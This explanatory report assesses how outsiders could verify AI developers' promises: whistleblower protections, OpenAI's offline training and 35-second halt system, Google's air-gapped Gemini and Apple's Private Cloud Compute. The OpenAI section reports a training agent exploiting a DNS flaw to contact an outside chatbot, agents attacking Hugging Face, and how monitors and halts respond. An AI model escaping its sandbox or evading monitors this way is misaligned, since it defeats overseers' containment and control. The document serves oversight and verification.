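The threat of lawsuits already affects what companies write. According to Basu, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale warns that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Duball reports that it also warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". US investors can sue over false or missing information in a prospectus, often without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

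Warnings in a prospectus are weaker evidence than they look, because lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. A reassuring statement in a prospectus is stronger evidence than the same words in a blog post. If a developer claims on its website that nobody has ever stolen its weights, but states in its prospectus only that it "may be unable to detect" theft, the prospectus is probably closer to what its lawyers are willing to defend.

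### People who can contradict the company

Regulators and courts need someone, often an employee, to tell them where to look. Anthropic's contractors might have misused its models for longer without the outside tip in April 2026.

SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

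The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks, so a contractor or a data-centre technician who saw somebody copying weights might have to rely on more general laws. It also covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR.

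That last gap bears on a dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reports being told the problem was the manner of communication with METR, but says talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

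Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, and both accounts may be partly true. A researcher could break a genuine rule about confidential information while giving an evaluator something it ought to have had. It would help to know exactly what the policy said, what the three passed on, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for similar breaches that didn't involve criticism of the company. Some of this could come out if the dispute went to court.

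Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, the dismissals could reduce how much outsiders learn by making other employees afraid to report problems. In the earlier example, 50 people knew about a secret project and each had a 2 percent chance of reporting it, so the chance of at least one report was about 64 percent. If fear halved each person's chance to 1 percent, the chance of at least one report would fall to about 40 percent. A customer who is reassured by the absence of employee complaints should therefore check how the company treated the last employee who complained.

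## Three current commitments assessed

OpenAI promises to train its most capable models without an internet connection. Google offers to run its Gemini models inside a customer's own country, and Apple says even its own staff can't read what people ask its AI servers. All three promises are concrete enough to restate as testable claims, as with the earlier example of weights stored in the United States.

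### OpenAI: offline training and a 35-second stop

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* appeared on 18 November 2026, four months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞's Japanese summary, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three barriers around frontier training. A sandbox limits what the model can access, a virtual machine separates the training job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

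The second promise is about stopping a model that misbehaves. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and "halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". If the system fails, output should stop too.

A testable version might read, "Since 18 November 2026, no job that trains a frontier model, at any site, has been able to exchange data with the public internet by any route, and every research job stops producing output within 35 seconds of a recorded order." A single message from a training job that reached an outside computer would disprove the first claim, and a research job still producing output 36 seconds after the order would disprove the second.

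Both promises cover only research. Once OpenAI's staff start using a new model in their daily work, it can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and from then on relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. So it is only partly true to tell customers that OpenAI keeps its unreleased models offline.

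The 35 seconds are also only the last part of the delay:

time until the model stops = time to notice + time to decide + time to halt

An incident on 20 September shows how much the other two matter. An agent in training exploited a flaw in the cluster's DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that stopping the job took 2.5 hours, more than 250 times as long as 35 seconds.

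OpenAI has since automated the decision for this kind of case, so a job should stop when the monitor detects internet access. With the same 15-minute detection time, the agent would have had less than 16 minutes of access. Other alerts may still wait for a person to decide. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that staff had to pause a job unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

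OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem. If each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 more actions in the 35 seconds before the halt. Stopping a model's output also may not stop a program the model has already started. OpenAI says the delay comes from how its system stores permissions, and it is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

### What outsiders have seen at OpenAI

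So far, the public evidence for both promises comes from OpenAI. On 16 November, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside it. The assignments quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mostly concern how models behave and whether OpenAI's monitors detect bad behaviour. METR's tests of the monitors could show how long OpenAI takes to notice a problem, but not whether a cable leads out of the building.

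The terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's Slack. Apollo's team has a list of approved employees and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

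Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff get six weeks of access, including to at least one model that only OpenAI uses internally, but can't publish results about such models. This limit matters more for the two containment promises, which are mainly about unreleased models. If Transluce happened to learn that one had escaped, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it can report which requests for access the company refused.

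Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits in public as essential, and Apollo has already used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training".

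Members of Congress have had less success than the assessors. In September, OpenAI answered lawmakers' questions about its incidents but didn't send the logs they had asked for. The Next Web reports that Representative Greg Casar called the refusal deeply concerning.

### How to test the two promises

A witnessed halt test would cause fairly little disruption. An assessor would choose a running job at random, give the order to stop, and time the response with a clock that OpenAI doesn't control. Control Room can pause a job as well as end it, so the test needn't destroy any work. If 299 random halts all finished in time, the assessor could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 fail. At two minutes each, the 299 pauses would take about ten hours of job time. The assessor should include some of the largest jobs, and should also switch off Control Room to see whether output stops.

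Outsiders would learn more from independent network records, because a leak can go undetected for hours, however quick the halt is. The cloud provider's count of outgoing data wouldn't be enough, since a question hidden in a DNS request may take only a few hundred bytes, far too little to stand out. The records would have to list every attempted connection and every domain name a machine looked up, and somebody other than OpenAI would have to hold them.

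An assessor could also register a web address, try to look it up from inside a training sandbox, and see whether the request arrives. If it did, that would prove the barrier leaks, but even if it didn't, an intelligent agent might find a route the assessor hadn't tried. This is a real concern with the models OpenAI now trains. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework.

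If the training machines really are offline, the list of outside connections should be very short and give away little, which would weaken any objection from OpenAI that network records reveal secrets.

### What OpenAI would lose, and a verdict

No law sets a penalty for missing the 35-second target. A false claim about containment might break the ban on false statements in California's SB 53. The case would be clearer if both promises were in the framework that OpenAI publishes and must follow under that law.

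The AI Kill Switch Act, still in committee in Congress in September, would go further by letting the homeland security secretary order a dangerous model shut down. CPO Magazine reports that a developer that failed to comply could be fined up to $20 million a day. That would give OpenAI a strong reason to make sure the halt works, though the fine would not apply to exaggerated claims in a blog post.

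The promises are precise and plausible, but outsiders can't yet check them. The most useful change would be for an outside body to hold the network records and publish a regular summary. OpenAI may eventually include such evidence in its safety cases, structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. For now, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

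OpenAI found the September leak itself, paused its most capable training until 1 October, and published times that make it look slow. A company that only wanted to reassure people would probably have left out the 2.5 hours. A reader could reasonably give more weight to this evidence or to the logs that Congress didn't get. A few witnessed tests would do more to settle the matter than further argument.

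### Google: Gemini inside the customer's country

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that customers can install in their own data centres. In 2025 Google began offering Gemini models on it, including on an "air-gapped" version meant to work without any connection to Google or the internet. A European defence ministry could, for example, run Gemini on machines in its own capital.

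That is a product description, and Google's obligations to a particular ministry depend on their contract. The description still shows which questions the missing connection would resolve and which the ministry has to settle in writing.

| Subject | What a real air gap settles | What the contract has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data | Questions and replies can't leave over a network | Whether backups, error reports and broken disks also stay in the country |
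| Model weights | The model runs without contacting Google | Which version of Gemini the ministry gets, whether it can keep using it after the contract ends, and who is liable if somebody steals it |
| Staff access | Nobody can log in from abroad | Whether Google, a local company or the ministry runs the machines, and who may enter the room |
| Updates | Google can't change the software remotely | How soon repairs arrive, whether the ministry can test or refuse them, and what happens if the US government forbids them |

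Suppliers usually want faulty parts back, and it is easy to forget that a disk sent away for repair may still contain readable files. The ministry can avoid this risk by keeping or destroying every disk.

A testable claim would be that Gemini processes the ministry's questions only on listed machines in named buildings, that those machines have no outside connection, and that nothing physical leaves without an entry in a register. An undeclared cable, a remote login or a missing disk would disprove it.

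The ministry controls the building, so it can run checks that customers of an ordinary cloud service can't. Its engineers can trace every cable and search for radio equipment. They can also leave the system sealed for three months and see whether it keeps working. If it stops because it can't reach a licence server, the promise was false.

Other people can check much less. A member of parliament or a citizen whose records the ministry holds would have to rely on the ministry, which may have good reasons for keeping the details secret. The air gap also doesn't show what Gemini learned in training, or whether an update contains a hidden flaw. Updates have to come in by hand, so the ministry can at least record their hashes and test them on a separate machine first.

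The CLOUD Act matters much less here than with an ordinary cloud if the ministry's own staff run the machines. An export ban or sanctions could still stop the updates. The installed model would keep running for a while, but it would fall behind newer ones and its security flaws would go unfixed.

The arrangement is much riskier for Google, which has to put valuable weights in a building that somebody else owns. In 2025 Google and Nvidia presented hardware encryption as the way to protect both the customer's questions and the model. But the ministry has physical access to the servers for as long as it likes, and attestation is weakest against an owner with that access. Google might reasonably trust an allied defence ministry, but anyone judging a promise about where Gemini's weights are should still check whether it covers these installations.

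The contract sets the penalty for a breach. A ministry that discovered a hidden connection would probably also cancel the order and tell its allies, which could cost Google far more than the penalty.

A customer that runs the machines itself can verify this promise more easily than the other two. For everyone else, the promise does little more than reassure unless the customer shares what it finds. The best improvement would be for the ministry to publish the clauses it signed on the four subjects in the table, which it could do without revealing where the machines are. A reader who worries mainly about being cut off by a foreign supplier could fairly judge the promise more harshly, because an air gap protects secrets much better than it protects the supply of updates.

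### Apple: servers that researchers can examine

Apple's devices handle simple AI requests themselves and send harder ones to a service called Private Cloud Compute. *Private Cloud Compute*, which Apple published when it launched the service in 2024, points out that if an ordinary cloud company promises not to record users' data, there is "generally no way for security researchers to verify this promise". A software update could accidentally start recording requests, and nobody outside the company would know.

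Apple's Private Cloud Compute combines attestation with a public record of software. Before a device sends a request, it checks that the server has attested to running a version in the record, then encrypts the request for that server. In June 2026 Apple extended the service from its own data centres to Google's, where it runs on Intel processors and Nvidia AI chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* repeats the central commitment that "all binaries will be published for public inspection". A binary is the built file that a computer runs.

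The testable claim is that only servers running a listed version can read a user's request, and that they keep nothing from it after they reply. A device that accepted an unlisted version would disprove this, as would a listed version that saved requests, or a request that later turned up on a disk or in an employee's hands.

A researcher can check much of this without asking permission. They can download the published software, compare its hash with the public record, run it on a Mac and look for code that stores or transmits data. According to the chapter list on ConductAtlas, Apple's security guide documents what an attestation contains and how to query the public record, so a researcher can write an independent checking program. Apple also promises to let researchers examine live Google-hosted servers in a special research mode, but access is through its bounty programme, so Apple has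 some say in who gets it.

People have used these tools to find problems. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27* describes a flaw that let an attacker write files with full administrator rights while a server was starting up. Attestation didn't cover the settings files involved, so a server could have passed the check with altered settings. Apple repaired the flaw and paid a $150,000 bounty. The discovery shows that a valid attestation doesn't cover everything on the server, but it is also good evidence that outsiders can catch Apple's mistakes. OpenAI's promises have not yet had a comparable test.

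### What Apple's users still take on trust

Some of Apple's builds aren't reproducible, according to research that SoftwareSeni cites. Outsiders can still study the published binaries, but that takes rare skill and a lot of time.

Hardware is the bigger gap. The TEE.fail attack on Intel's attestation keys requires physical access, which Google has to all its own machines. Apple has prepared for this better than most companies. For any part that could leak users' data, it requires attestation that traces back to at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key wouldn't be enough. It also keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the service. But Google's Titan security chip is part of the design, and if Google is one of the two vendors, the second check protects users less from Google than from anyone else. The record also can't rule out that someone tampered with a machine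 before Apple listed it.

Apple also tries to prevent anyone from steering a particular person's requests to a compromised server. This makes spying on one person harder but not impossible. If one server in 1,000 were compromised and each request went to a random server, someone who made 1,000 requests would have about a 63 percent chance of reaching a compromised server at least once.

Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) is part of a SOC 3 report, a security audit report that companies can make public. It covers the system that prepares the service's servers, from May 2025 to April 2026. Apple announced the move to Google's data centres after that period, so the report is weak evidence about the machines there. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write that the new platform meets Apple's security goals, but they work for Google and are assessing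 their own company's product.

The service also doesn't promise where it will process requests. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple and Google haven't disclosed which Google regions they use. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer asks what proof users can get of where a request went, and whether a regulated business can keep its requests in one region. A bank legally required to do so would need a written answer from Apple, because attestation doesn't include a location.

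In June, Apple was still adding protections to the Google machines and expected to continue over the summer. It planned to update the security guide later in the year, so a researcher should check that the guide covers the Google machines before applying its guarantees to them.

Breaking the promise would mainly hurt Apple's reputation, which is worth a great deal to a company that advertises privacy. Apple could also face a consumer-law case like the one against TRUSTe. The bounties add a small cost, which Apple pays only when somebody shows that a protection has failed.

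Of the three promises, Apple's is the strongest for someone with no special access. Outsiders get good evidence about the software but much weaker evidence about the people with physical access to the servers. It would help most if an independent inspector visited Google's data centres at short notice and compared the machines with Apple's record. A reader who worries mainly about careless logging might prefer reproducible builds to inspections and could already consider the evidence good enough, but a diplomat whom a government might target should be more cautious.

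### The three promises compared

| | OpenAI | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Frontier training has no internet access, and research jobs stop within 35 seconds of an order | Gemini runs in the customer's building with no outside connection | Servers run only listed software and keep nothing after replying |
| Who can check today | Nobody outside in full. Assessors see parts of OpenAI's research and monitoring | The customer, almost completely | Any skilled researcher for the software, almost nobody for the hardware |
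| What would show it false | An outside computer receives a message from a training job, or a job writes for longer than 35 seconds | A hidden cable, a remote login or an unrecorded disk | A device accepts unlisted software, or a user's request turns up later |
| Penalty | Reputation, and possibly a California fine for a false statement | Contract damages and lost orders | Reputation, bounties and possible consumer-law cases |
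| Verdict | Precise, but outsiders can't yet confirm it | Strong for the customer, weak for the public | Strong on software, weaker on physical access |
| Best single change | An outside body holds the network records | The customer publishes the clauses it signed | An independent inspector checks the machines |
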